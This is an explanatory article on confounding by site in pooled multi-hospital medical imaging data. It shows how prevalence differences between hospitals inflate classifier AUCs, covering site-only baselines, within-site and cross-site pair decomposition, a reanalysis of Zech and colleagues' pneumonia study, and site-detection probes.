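# Confounding by site in pooled multi-hospital imaging data

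## How pooling hospitals makes the hospital predict the disease

Confounding by site occurs in medical image collections from more than one hospital when a disease is more common at some of the hospitals than at others and the images carry traces of where they were taken. A computer program trained on these images to recognise the disease can then do well partly by recognising the hospital. Researchers class this as shortcut learning, meaning that the program uses cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but are not signs of the disease. In a 2024 scoping review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues found that most machine-learning studies in the field neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

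Here, "site" means the hospital, department or dataset that an image comes from, along with its scanners, procedures and patients. Developers usually pool sites because they need more data. *Pooling Image Datasets With Multiple Covariate Shift and Imbalance* (2024) notes that a single institution often has only a small sample.

### Classifiers, test sets and AUC

An image classifier takes a scan and returns a score between 0 and 1, which its developers usually read as the probability of disease. Most classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, the developers supply scans labeled as disease present or absent according to a laboratory test, a radiologist or a written report, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the values to reduce the scores' average error.

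Developers keep some labelled scans out of training so they can test the finished model on new images. Internal test data come from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and external test data come from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study that pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health.

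Prevalence is the share of a site's images that carry the disease label. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have an excellent AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

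### Two hospitals and three arrows

Suppose Hospitals A and B each contribute 10,000 chest X-rays to a pooled dataset. The disease is present in 30% of A's images and 3% of B's, so A contributes 3,000 images with the disease and 7,000 without it, while B contributes 300 and 9,700. About 91% of the pool's 3,300 images with the disease therefore come from A. This statistical link between hospital and label is called the site–label association.

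A causal diagram with three arrows shows how hospital and disease become associated in pooled data. The first arrow runs from the disease to the image, since an infected lung looks different from a clear one. The second runs from the site to the image, because a site's scanners, protocols and software affect how its images look. A site signature is any property of an image that can be used to identify its site. The third arrow runs from the site to the label. A hospital does not usually cause its patients' disease, but referral and admission determine which patients it sees. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, therefore treat hospital admission as a form of selection that shifts prevalence.

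Site is thus a confounder because it affects both how the image looks and how often the label is positive. The scanner's effects on the image and the disease can be correlated in the pooled data even if neither influences the other. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a simple example in which one site has only Siemens scanners and another only Philips, so any difference in disease between the sites is also a difference between manufacturers. Real sites usually differ in several ways at once. *Equivariance Allows Handling Multiple Nuisance Variables When Analyzing Pooled Neuroimaging Datasets* (2022) shows these in a diagram with separate arrows for patients' age and sex, the scanner, and prevalence.

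Large gaps in prevalence between hospitals are common. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, includes so many intensive-care patients that its labels differ substantially from those of a general hospital population. Labelling methods can widen these gaps. Zech and colleagues traced the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai partly to bedridden inpatients and partly to their own labelling software, which counted a scan as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The labelled prevalence can therefore differ between hospitals by more than the true rate of disease does.

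### What the network learns from the pool

Write $y=1$ for a positive label and $y=0$ for a negative one, $x$ for the image, $s$ for the site and $\pi_s$ for the prevalence there. Bayes' rule, applied within one hospital, gives the odds of disease once the image is known:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x,s)}{P(y=0\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(x\mid y=1,s)}{P(x\mid y=0,s)}\times\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. It tells how many times more probable such an image is for a diseased patient of that hospital than for a healthy one. The second factor is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image. With logarithms the product becomes a sum:

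$$\operatorname{logit}P(y=1\mid x,s)=\log\frac{P(x\mid y=1,s)}{P(x\mid y=0,s)}+\operatorname{logit}(\pi_s),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The network doesn't receive $s$ as an input, but if the image reveals its site, then $x$ determines $s$, and $P(y=1\mid x) = P(y=1\mid x,s)$. The probability of disease given the image alone therefore includes the prevalence term.

Training pushes the network towards this sum. If a fraction $p$ of the images of one kind are diseased and the network gives them all the score $q$, their average loss under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q=p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals the true frequency of disease among images of that kind, and the kind can be defined partly by the hospital the images came from, such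 as Hospital A.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general version of this. A score is calibrated for a group if, for example, one in five members with a score of 0.2 has the condition. They showed that a model's average departure from calibration by group is at most a constant times the square root of its excess error, which is its error above that of the ideal predictor that knows the group. So a model whose error is close to the ideal predictor's is nearly calibrated for every group, even if its developers trained it without group labels. A model can get this close when the group can be inferred approximately from the data, the model is flexible enough and there are plenty of training examples.

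Their data concerned income and criminal reoffending. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, apply the result to medical images, where ordinary training calibrates the predictions for each group to that group's prevalence in the training set. They think this also holds for foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers now often leave frozen while training only a small classifier on top. If the frozen features contain the site and the site correlates with the label, the classifier is likely to use it.

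Before anyone examines the anatomy, the odds of disease are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, at Hospital A and 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, at Hospital B. The odds at A are about 14 times those at B, so the ideal score for the pooled data depends on the hospital.

| Likelihood ratio of the image evidence | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 68% | 13% |
| 14 | 86% | 30% |
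| 100 | 98% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

An image from B needs evidence fourteen times as strong to reach the score that an uninformative image from A gets for nothing.

These scores are correct for patients at A and B, but they estimate the probability of disease given both the image and the hospital. The developer probably wanted an estimate based only on the anatomy.

Confounding by site differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training images and does worse on new images from the same source. An internal test exposes overfitting but not confounding by site, because the site–label association also holds in the internal test data, where using it still improves the results. Zech and colleagues made the same point about their own networks, which they had stopped training as soon as results on held-out images stopped improving. More images from the same pool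 do not help either, since they only let the network estimate the prevalence term more precisely. In the income data of Liu and colleagues, scores came closer to calibration by group as training examples increased, but the gap in scores between people in different groups who had the same outcome did not close.

The likelihood ratio in this derivation may also differ between hospitals, for instance if patients at A arrive with more advanced disease. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it does not. In its model, disease and imaging conditions produce an image in the same way everywhere, and only the prevalence term changes from site to site. This leaves only one term to correct, but Castro and colleagues list several ways the assumption can fail, including different labelling policies and a disease that looks different in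 different populations.

### When the image gives away only a hint of its site

Site need not be legible with certainty. Suppose an image contains some disease evidence and, separately, a signature $a$ that depends only on the site. The likelihood ratio of the disease evidence then multiplies the odds of a blended prevalence,

$$\tilde\pi(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,\pi_s,$$

in which each hospital's prevalence counts in proportion to the probability that the image came from there. With no usable signature, every image in the example gets the pool's overall prevalence of 16.5%. If the signature points to A with 80% probability, the blend is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% = 24.6%, and if it points to B with 80% probability the blend is 8.4%. The odds still differ by a factor of about 3.6. At 99% certainty the factor is 12.5, most of the way to the full 14.

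Identifying the site imperfectly can also distort the ranking of patients within a hospital. When the network identifies the site perfectly, the prevalence term is the same for every image from hospital A, so it doesn't affect how A's patients rank against each other. But if the network infers the site from a noisy signature, the term varies among A's images, and a healthy patient whose scan looks more typical of A is ranked higher.

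### Two conditions, and one that makes matters worse

The formula shows that the site can add to the prediction through this route only if two conditions hold. Images must carry a readable site signature, or the blended prevalence is the same for all of them. Prevalence must also differ between the sites, or the second term is a constant. The strength of the site–label association matters too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that networks learn a shortcut more easily the more strongly it correlates with the label.

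The problem is worse when the image gives weak evidence of disease. In the table above, the gap between the hospitals is tenfold when the image is uninformative and hardly exists at a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on the effect. For the ideal predictor, the average gap in scores between groups, among people with the same outcome, is at least the spread in prevalence multiplied by the share of the label's variance that remains unexplained once image and group are known. In the running example, the spread is 13.5 percentage points (each hospital's distance from 16.5%), so if half the variance remains unexplained, the gap is at least 6.75 points. If the image settles the diagnosis, the lower bound is zero and an ideal learner would have no use for the hospital.

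Real networks can use a shortcut that an ideal learner would ignore. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found that standard training can produce a model that uses the shortcut even when the genuine feature determines the label completely. Ease of learning seems to be a large part of the reason. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the poorer predictor. Their experiment did not involve scans, but a site signature may well have the same advantage, because a scanner's noise or contrast covers the whole frame and an early tumour covers very little of it.

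In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel reported an experiment from the early 2020s that fits this account. They pooled pneumonia X-rays of small children from Guangzhou with X-rays of adults from the United States, and varied how strongly the label was associated with the dataset. They tested on held-out images without that association. Pneumonia was easy to detect in the children (AUC 0.99 after balanced training) and hard in the adults (0.77). When 95% of each class came from a single dataset, the AUC fell only to 0.98 for the children but to about 0.69 for the adults. Part of the adults' drop may reflect how few adults of the rarer class remained to learn from.

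### The same effect inside one hospital

A single hospital can contain several sites, as the term is used here. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and a network identified which department each image came from without error. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they later looked through the images by hand. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* raises the extreme possibility of a machine used only for patients in a COVID-19 ward.

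*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in PadChest, a collection from one Spanish hospital. There were 29 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) among some 34,700 training images from one maker's scanners and 219 among some 34,400 from another's, more than a sevenfold difference in prevalence. The researchers saw patterns that would fit a scanner shortcut, but it is less clear whether their model used one, because the test set held only four positive images from the first maker and those scanners also stamped a letter "R" on the film.

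### Decodable, relied upon, harmful

Three claims about a model are easy to run together, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Site is decodable when a separate classifier can predict it from the images or from the model's internal features. This is common, and on its own proves little. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trained networks to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A second classifier could identify the scanner from such a network's internal features with an AUC of 0.91, and the hospital with an AUC of 0.77. Yet the directions in feature space that the network used for anatomy were almost unrelated to those that separated the scanners. The two sets of directions began to align when the researchers rebuilt the training set so that most images of each body part came from one scanner. Alignment is indirect evidence, because features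 can be correlated even when the directions are not, but the difference between the two results is what the prevalence condition predicts.

Reliance means that the site signature changes the disease score while the disease evidence stays fixed. A feature can accompany a gap in performance without causing it. *DDxBasis* (2026) compared how well a chest X-ray classifier ranked patients when an imaging variable agreed with the label and when it opposed it. For the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the AUC differed by 0.225, a clear case of reliance. For rotated films, which have black corners, it differed by 0.046. Painting out the corners left that gap at 0.051, so the corners did not cause it.

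Whether the site term does harm depends on where the model is used. If A and B use it and their prevalences hold steady, the site term makes the probabilities more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues observe that even where the association weakens at a new site, using it may still help. But at a Hospital C with scanners like A's and patients like B's, the model would give a scan with no evidence either way a score of 30%, when 3% would be right.

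The patients at risk are those whose site suggests the wrong diagnosis. An image is aligned if a guess from site alone ("diseased" at A, "healthy" at B) would label it correctly, and misaligned if it would not. Kina and Petersen measured performance on the two kinds separately for a different shortcut, the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. In their training data, three quarters of the positive images showed a drain and three quarters of the negative ones did not, a weaker association than the one between site and disease at A and B. A conventionally trained network reached an AUC of 0.995 on aligned images but only 0.23 on misaligned ones, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their test set had only 100 images, and they kept only X-rays in which it was easy to tell whether a drain was present, so a drop this large is probably near the upper end.

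A model may fail on a new scanner even if it doesn't rely on scanner information. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* points out that the images may be noisier or the anatomy may look different. How well the scanner can be decoded from a model is also a poor guide to whether the model will fail. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared eleven pretrained networks on images of blood cells. The scanner could be decoded almost perfectly from all of them, even among cells of a single type, and the small differences in decodability had no significant correlation with how much accuracy each network lost on data from elsewhere.

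## Measuring how much of the label the hospital alone predicts

Before training a model, a developer can measure how well the hospital alone predicts the disease label. This requires only each image's site and label. The developer scores every image with the disease prevalence at its site, then computes the AUC of those scores against the labels. This AUC is called the site-only baseline.

### The baseline for two hospitals

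Let $a$ be the share of the diseased images that come from the hospital with the higher prevalence, and $b$ the share of the healthy images that come from it. The AUC is a statement about pairs, so draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. With probability $a(1-b)$ the diseased image comes from the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy one from the other, and the baseline ranks the pair correctly. With probability $(1-a)b$ it is the other way round, and the baseline ranks the pair wrongly. Otherwise both images come from the same hospital and have the same score, and the AUC counts a tie as half. Adding these up gives

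$$\text{AUC}_{\text{site}}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=0.5+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

In the running example, Hospital A supplies 3,000 of the 3,300 diseased images ($a=0.909$) and 7,000 of the 16,700 healthy ones ($b=0.419$), so the baseline is about 0.745. A network could reach that figure on this pool by identifying the hospital, without learning anything about lungs.

The baseline depends on how many images each site contributes as well as on prevalence. At Mount Sinai, the prevalence of pneumonia differed by eight percentage points between the wards and the emergency department, but the baseline is only 0.51 because 28,841 of the portable X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied came from the wards and only 2,235 from the emergency department. In PadChest, the Spanish collection, the prevalence of pneumothorax differed by only about half a percentage point between the two makes of scanner,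 yet the baseline is 0.69 because one make accounted for 219 of the 248 cases and only about half of the healthy images. When a disease is rare everywhere, the ratio between the prevalences affects the baseline much more than the difference between them.

Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, can show no sign that the hospital predicts the label. At hospitals A and B, calling every patient healthy is right 83.5% of the time. Knowing the hospital doesn't improve on that, because most patients at each hospital are healthy.

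### More than two sites

With many sites, the developer can train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the site code alone. It learns each site's prevalence and ranks the images accordingly. The same result follows from counting. If $p_s$ is the share of diseased images from site $s$, $q_s$ the share of healthy ones and $\pi_s$ the prevalence there, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{site}}=\sum_{\pi_s>\pi_t}p_s\,q_t+\tfrac12\sum_{\pi_s=\pi_t}p_s\,q_t.$$

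The prevalences should come from the training images and the AUC from held-out ones. Otherwise small sites inflate the result. If every site had contributed a single image, for example, the site code would appear to predict the label perfectly.

ABIDE-I (the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange) is a public collection of brain scans that researchers use to train autism classifiers. *Multisite Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network Classifier* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of participants with and without autism at each of the collection's 17 sites, for a total of 505 with autism and 530 without. The share with autism ranges from 14 of 36 at SDSU to 46 of 71 at USM, but most sites recruited the two groups in nearly equal numbers. Applying the formula to these counts gives a site-only AUC of about 0.57. Guessing the more common label at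 each site would be right for 55% of the participants.

A baseline computed from hospital names will miss associations between the label and a scanner or department, so the baseline is worth repeating with every scanner and department code in the files.

### Pairs from one hospital and pairs from two

The baseline measures how much the site could contribute. To see what it may have contributed to a trained model's AUC, split that AUC by where the two images in each pair come from. A random pair has its diseased image from site $s$ and its healthy image from site $t$ with probability $p_s q_t$, so by the law of total probability

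$$\text{AUC}=\sum_s\sum_t p_s\,q_t\,\text{AUC}_{s,t},$$

where $\text{AUC}_{s,t}$ is the chance that the model ranks a diseased image from $s$ above a healthy one from $t$. Terms with $s=t$ are the within-site AUCs. The others concern cross-site pairs, in which the two images come from different sites.

In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) state this split for any number of groups of people. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical machine learning, writes out the four terms for two groups. Here are the four kinds of pair in the running example.

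| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs | Ranking by site alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 38.1% | tie |
| B | B | 5.3% | tie |
| A | B | 52.8% | correct |
| B | A | 3.8% | wrong |

Ranking images by hospital alone orders more than half of all positive-negative pairs correctly and fewer than 4% wrongly. The remaining 43.4% are pairs from the same hospital. Suppose a network has a within-site AUC of 0.75 at both hospitals and also ranks every image from A above every image from B. Its pooled AUC is 0.528 + 0.434 × 0.75, or about 0.85. If it ignored the hospital and ranked cross-site pairs as well as within-site pairs, its pooled AUC would be 0.75. The extra 0.10 doesn't help a doctor at either hospital distinguish positive from negative patients.

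For this reason, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, recommended the within-centre figure for any model that supports decisions within a centre, such as whom to treat. Cross-site pairs matter if several hospitals share one queue, for example when a central team reads the most urgent scans first. Even then, the average over cross-site pairs hides which patients are worse off. Pairs whose positive case comes from one hospital need a separate figure from pairs whose positive case comes from the other, because a site term raises one figure and lowers the other.

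Kallus and Zhou found a gap of this kind between the sexes. They fitted a logistic regression to data from the Framingham study, a long-running study of heart disease. Although the model's AUC was 0.768 within each sex, it ranked a man who went on to have the outcome above a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, and an affected woman above an unaffected man only 73.7% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in risk, as it may between hospitals.

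### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues published the best-known measurement of these quantities in medical imaging in 2018. They assembled 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems, with 42,396 from Mount Sinai, 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. The prevalence of pneumonia, based on the labels, was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained one model on Mount Sinai's images, one on NIH's and one on both, and used Indiana's only for testing. At Mount Sinai and NIH they held back a fifth of the patients for testing, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

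The researchers added a site-only baseline after outside reviewers read the analysis. Ranking the held-out images from Mount Sinai and NIH by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (95% confidence interval 0.855 to 0.866). The formula gives nearly the same AUC, 0.857, for the full collection, where Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positive images and 20.1% of the negative ones.

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pool, higher than both the baseline and the single-hospital networks, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals. Zech and colleagues thought the network had probably adjusted its scores to each hospital's prevalence, which it could do because the hospital could be identified from the images almost without error.

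The paper does not divide the joint network's AUC between within-site and cross-site pairs, but its published figures are enough to do so. In the full collection, 73.1% of pairs match a positive image from Mount Sinai with a negative one from NIH, and 1.7% match them the other way round, so about three quarters of all pairs are cross-site. Another 18.4% lie within Mount Sinai and 6.8% within NIH. With AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 respectively, these within-site pairs contribute 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or 0.198, to the joint network's overall AUC of 0.931. The remaining 0.733 must come from the cross-site pairs, so the network ranked about 98% of those correctly. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each network.

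| Trained on | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on the pool of both | AUC at Indiana | Cross-site pairs ranked correctly (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 89% |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 79% |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 | 98% |
| Site only, no images | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 | 98% |

The joint network did about as well on cross-site pairs as a program given only the hospital. If it had ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and kept its actual ranking within each hospital, its pooled AUC would have been about 0.93, which is what Zech and colleagues measured. This doesn't prove that it ranked the images that way, because another ordering could give the same AUC, and the published figures don't separate cross-site pairs by which hospital the pneumonia patient came from. But the figures are compatible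 with a network that misranked nearly every pair of an NIH patient with pneumonia and a Mount Sinai patient without it. Such pairs are so rare in the pool that misranking all of them lowers the AUC by less than two points.

The single-hospital networks serve as a control, because neither could have learned that pneumonia was more common at one hospital than at the other. The Mount Sinai network still ranked 89% of cross-site pairs correctly, better than it did within either hospital. Several things could explain this. Pneumonia may have been easier to see in Mount Sinai's bedridden inpatients, and NIH's patients without pneumonia may have had clearer lungs. The network may also have learned cues from the differences between Mount Sinai's own departments. Whatever the reason, the site–label association does not explain the whole 98%, so only the rise from 79% and 89% needs explaining.

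Better diagnosis is unlikely to explain that rise, because the joint network ranked patients within each hospital about as well as the network trained on that hospital's images alone. It scored 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH, with widely overlapping confidence intervals in both cases.

Zech and colleagues set the joint network's threshold separately for each test set so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network correctly cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia in the pool, but only 45.1% of those at Mount Sinai and 23.4% of those at NIH. A hospital like NIH that relied on the pooled figure would expect false alarms for about three in ten of its patients without pneumonia, but would get them for about three in four.

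### The same hospitals with the prevalence rearranged

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways besides prevalence. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts from the two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall prevalence was always 5% and was the same for men and women, so only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on held-out images from that cohort and on images from Indiana. The site-only figures in the table come from the formula, using the designed prevalences.

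| Cohort | Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Site-only baseline (calculated) | Internal AUC (95% interval) | AUC at Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| Balanced | 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
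| NIH mild | 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance, whichever hospital had the extra cases. All four imbalanced networks scored significantly higher on their own pools than the balanced network did on its pool, although all five networks were trained on the same numbers of images and cases.

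The rise is larger when Mount Sinai has the cases, even though the site-only baseline is the same in both directions. This may be because almost all within-site pairs in the severe cohorts come from the hospital with the disease, and networks ranked pneumonia more accurately at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If the two severe networks ranked all cross-site pairs by hospital, their internal AUCs would imply within-site AUCs of about 0.80 when Mount Sinai had the cases and 0.69 when NIH had them. The 0.80 matches the network trained on all of Mount Sinai's data. The 0.69 is a little below the 0.75 of the network trained on all of NIH's data, as one might expect from a much smaller training set. Ranking by hospital could therefore explain the internal gains without any improvement in reading X-rays.

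The Indiana column is harder to interpret. The AUC there falls as the imbalance grows in either direction, as the researchers had predicted. It may fall because some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's and others more like NIH's, so that the site term ranks Indiana's patients partly by that resemblance. But Indiana had only 39 positive images, and all five intervals overlap. The significance tests that Zech and colleagues emphasise compare each network's internal AUC with its own AUC at Indiana. That gap would appear even if the site term did no harm at Indiana, because it raises the internal AUC by helping to rank pairs of patients from different hospitals, and a test set from one hospital has no such pairs. Comparing the networks with each other at Indiana is a better test of harm. The balanced network's AUC there was 0.732 and the imbalanced networks' were 0.641 to 0.703, which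 suggests harm but does not establish it.

Of the three original networks, the joint network had the highest AUC at Indiana, 0.815 (0.745 to 0.885), although its training data were the most lopsided of all. The Mount Sinai network reached 0.756 (0.674 to 0.838) and the NIH network 0.725 (0.644 to 0.807). With 39 positive cases, this ordering could be due to chance. It could also be real, because the joint network trained on far more images than any engineered cohort contained, and on more varied images than either hospital could offer alone. A network can rely on the site and still rank patients at a new hospital better than a network trained on data with no site–label association.

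Zech and colleagues count the joint network's drop from 0.931 to 0.815 as one of three cases, out of five comparisons, in which a network did significantly worse outside its training hospitals than inside. But the same network scored slightly below 0.815 within Mount Sinai and well below it at NIH. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the absence of cross-site pairs in the Indiana data, and there is little sign that the network performs worse on Indiana's X-rays. The other two drops, between Mount Sinai and NIH in each direction, compare one hospital with another, so cross-site pairs don't affect them.

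### Later evidence from heart recordings

The same problem has since appeared in work on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) examined K-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into K parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. It found that using this method on pooled data overestimates how well a classifier will work on a new source. Each test part comes from the same pool as the training data, so any link between source and label carries over. However, the overestimate reflects everything that can make a classifier perform worse at a new source, not only confounding by site.

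Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff (*Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*, 2026) trained a network to tell which cohort an ECG came from, using 70,075 recordings from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right 93.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which is less sensitive to differences in cohort size, was 77.1%, so it probably did worse on the smaller cohorts. The researchers could not trace its success to the recording device, the software or the make-up of the populations.

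They then compared an outcome that is easy to read from an ECG, the patient's sex, with a difficult one, diabetes, and varied how evenly the outcome was spread across the cohorts. They found bias only when the outcome was both hard to detect and unevenly spread. This agrees with the theory that the site term matters most when the evidence of disease is weak, and it means that the same site-only baseline can be harmless for one label and a serious problem for another.

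Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues advise anyone who pools cohorts to train such a cohort-detecting model as a baseline. They hold that the strength of the bias can be obtained directly and used to estimate unbiased results. Their baseline complements the one computed from site codes, which assumes that the site is known for certain, whereas a network has to infer it from the recording. If the signature in the recording depends only on the site, it cannot rank patients better than the true site code does, so the site-code baseline is an upper limit on what a network can gain from prevalence differences alone. Scoring each recording by the average of the cohorts' prevalences, weighted by the detector's probability for each cohort, would estimate how much of that gain a network can achieve.

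### Why beating the baseline proves little

A model that outperforms a site-only baseline may still be using site information. Wang, Guo and Guo (2026), in *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling*, trained a network to recognise autism from the functional brain scans in ABIDE-I and reported an AUC of 0.934. As a check, they fitted a logistic regression to the site codes alone, which reached an AUC of about 0.67 and an accuracy of 64.6%. Because this was far below their network's result, they concluded that the network was "not merely exploiting site identity".

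The conclusion is literally correct, because site identity alone could not have produced 0.934. But the comparison doesn't show that the network made no use of site, though a reader could easily think it does. The joint pneumonia network also beat its baseline, 0.931 to 0.861, and its result looks very much like sorting images by hospital first and by the appearance of the lungs second. Any model that uses site and also has some ability to detect disease will beat a baseline that uses only site.

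How much a network could gain from the shortcut depends on the pool, and in ABIDE-I it could gain little. About 92% of pairs in Gao and colleagues' table are cross-site, but the sites' shares of autistic participants are so similar that sorting strictly by site would get many of those pairs wrong. A model that sorted this way could not exceed an AUC of about 0.61, even if it ranked participants perfectly within every site. The odds of autism at USM are about 2.9 times those at SDSU, the widest gap between any two sites, whereas the odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai were over 40 times those at NIH. Wang and colleagues' network probably relies little, if at all, on the site's prevalence. The small gap in prevalence is much better evidence for this than the network's margin over the baseline.

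The reported baseline looks too high. Counting from Gao and colleagues' table gave 0.57 and 55%, against the reported 0.67 and 64.6%. Wang and colleagues used a larger version of the collection, with 1,112 participants and 20 site codes, but 77 more people and a finer division of a few sites seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. A developer can catch such discrepancies in minutes by computing the baseline both by counting and with a classifier.

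Wang and colleagues also tried to limit confounding by keeping the mix of sites and diagnoses nearly the same in every part of their cross-validation. This makes the parts comparable, but it also reproduces the site–label association in every test set, so a network that had learned the association would score higher on each one. They left testing on unseen sites for future work.

A within-site AUC would have been more informative than the margin over the baseline, because a term that is the same for every patient at a site cannot raise it. It would still be incomplete. A network that detects the site imperfectly may rank patients within a hospital less accurately as a result, and further tests on the finished model are needed to determine whether the site signature changes its scores.

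Averaging the within-site AUC over many small sites also takes care, because each site's estimate is imprecise and the average can depend on how the sites are weighted. The smallest site in Gao and colleagues' table has 12 people with autism and 14 without, so its AUC is calculated from only 168 pairs. Van Klaveren and colleagues compared weightings for a model that predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. The average within-centre AUC was 0.75 when every centre had equal weight. It was 0.84 when they weighted each centre by the apparent precision of its estimate, as is common in meta-analysis, partly because a small centre with a very high AUC also appeared very precise.

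Van Klaveren and colleagues recommended a random-effects average, which allows for real differences between centres. In their data this average was 0.77, with an expected range of 0.60 to 0.95 at another centre. The split of the pooled AUC weights by the number of pairs, which is right for explaining where a pooled figure came from but lets the largest hospitals dominate. Two of the 35 centres in van Klaveren's data largely determined the pair-weighted average.

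## Testing whether the images reveal their hospital

The site-only baseline assumes the hospital is known. A network receives only the image, so it can use a difference in prevalence between hospitals only if the hospital can be inferred from the image. A developer can test for this by training a classifier to predict the site instead of the disease.

### Site classifiers and linear probes

A site classifier predicts the hospital from the image itself. The developer draws the same number of images from each site, trains an ordinary image network to predict the site, and measures its accuracy on new patients. The patients have to be new because the network could otherwise identify the hospital by recognising a patient from the training data.

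A linear probe tests an existing model, such as a disease classifier. The developer freezes the model, runs the images through it and records its features, the numbers that one of its internal layers computes for each image. A simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, then learns to predict the site from a weighted sum of those numbers. The layer to probe is the one that feeds the disease score, because the result depends on the layer. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a network on X-rays from NIH and from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital. Their probe distinguished the two collections 98.9% of the time from the features that a disease classifier would use, but 89.1% of the time from a later layer used only for pretraining.

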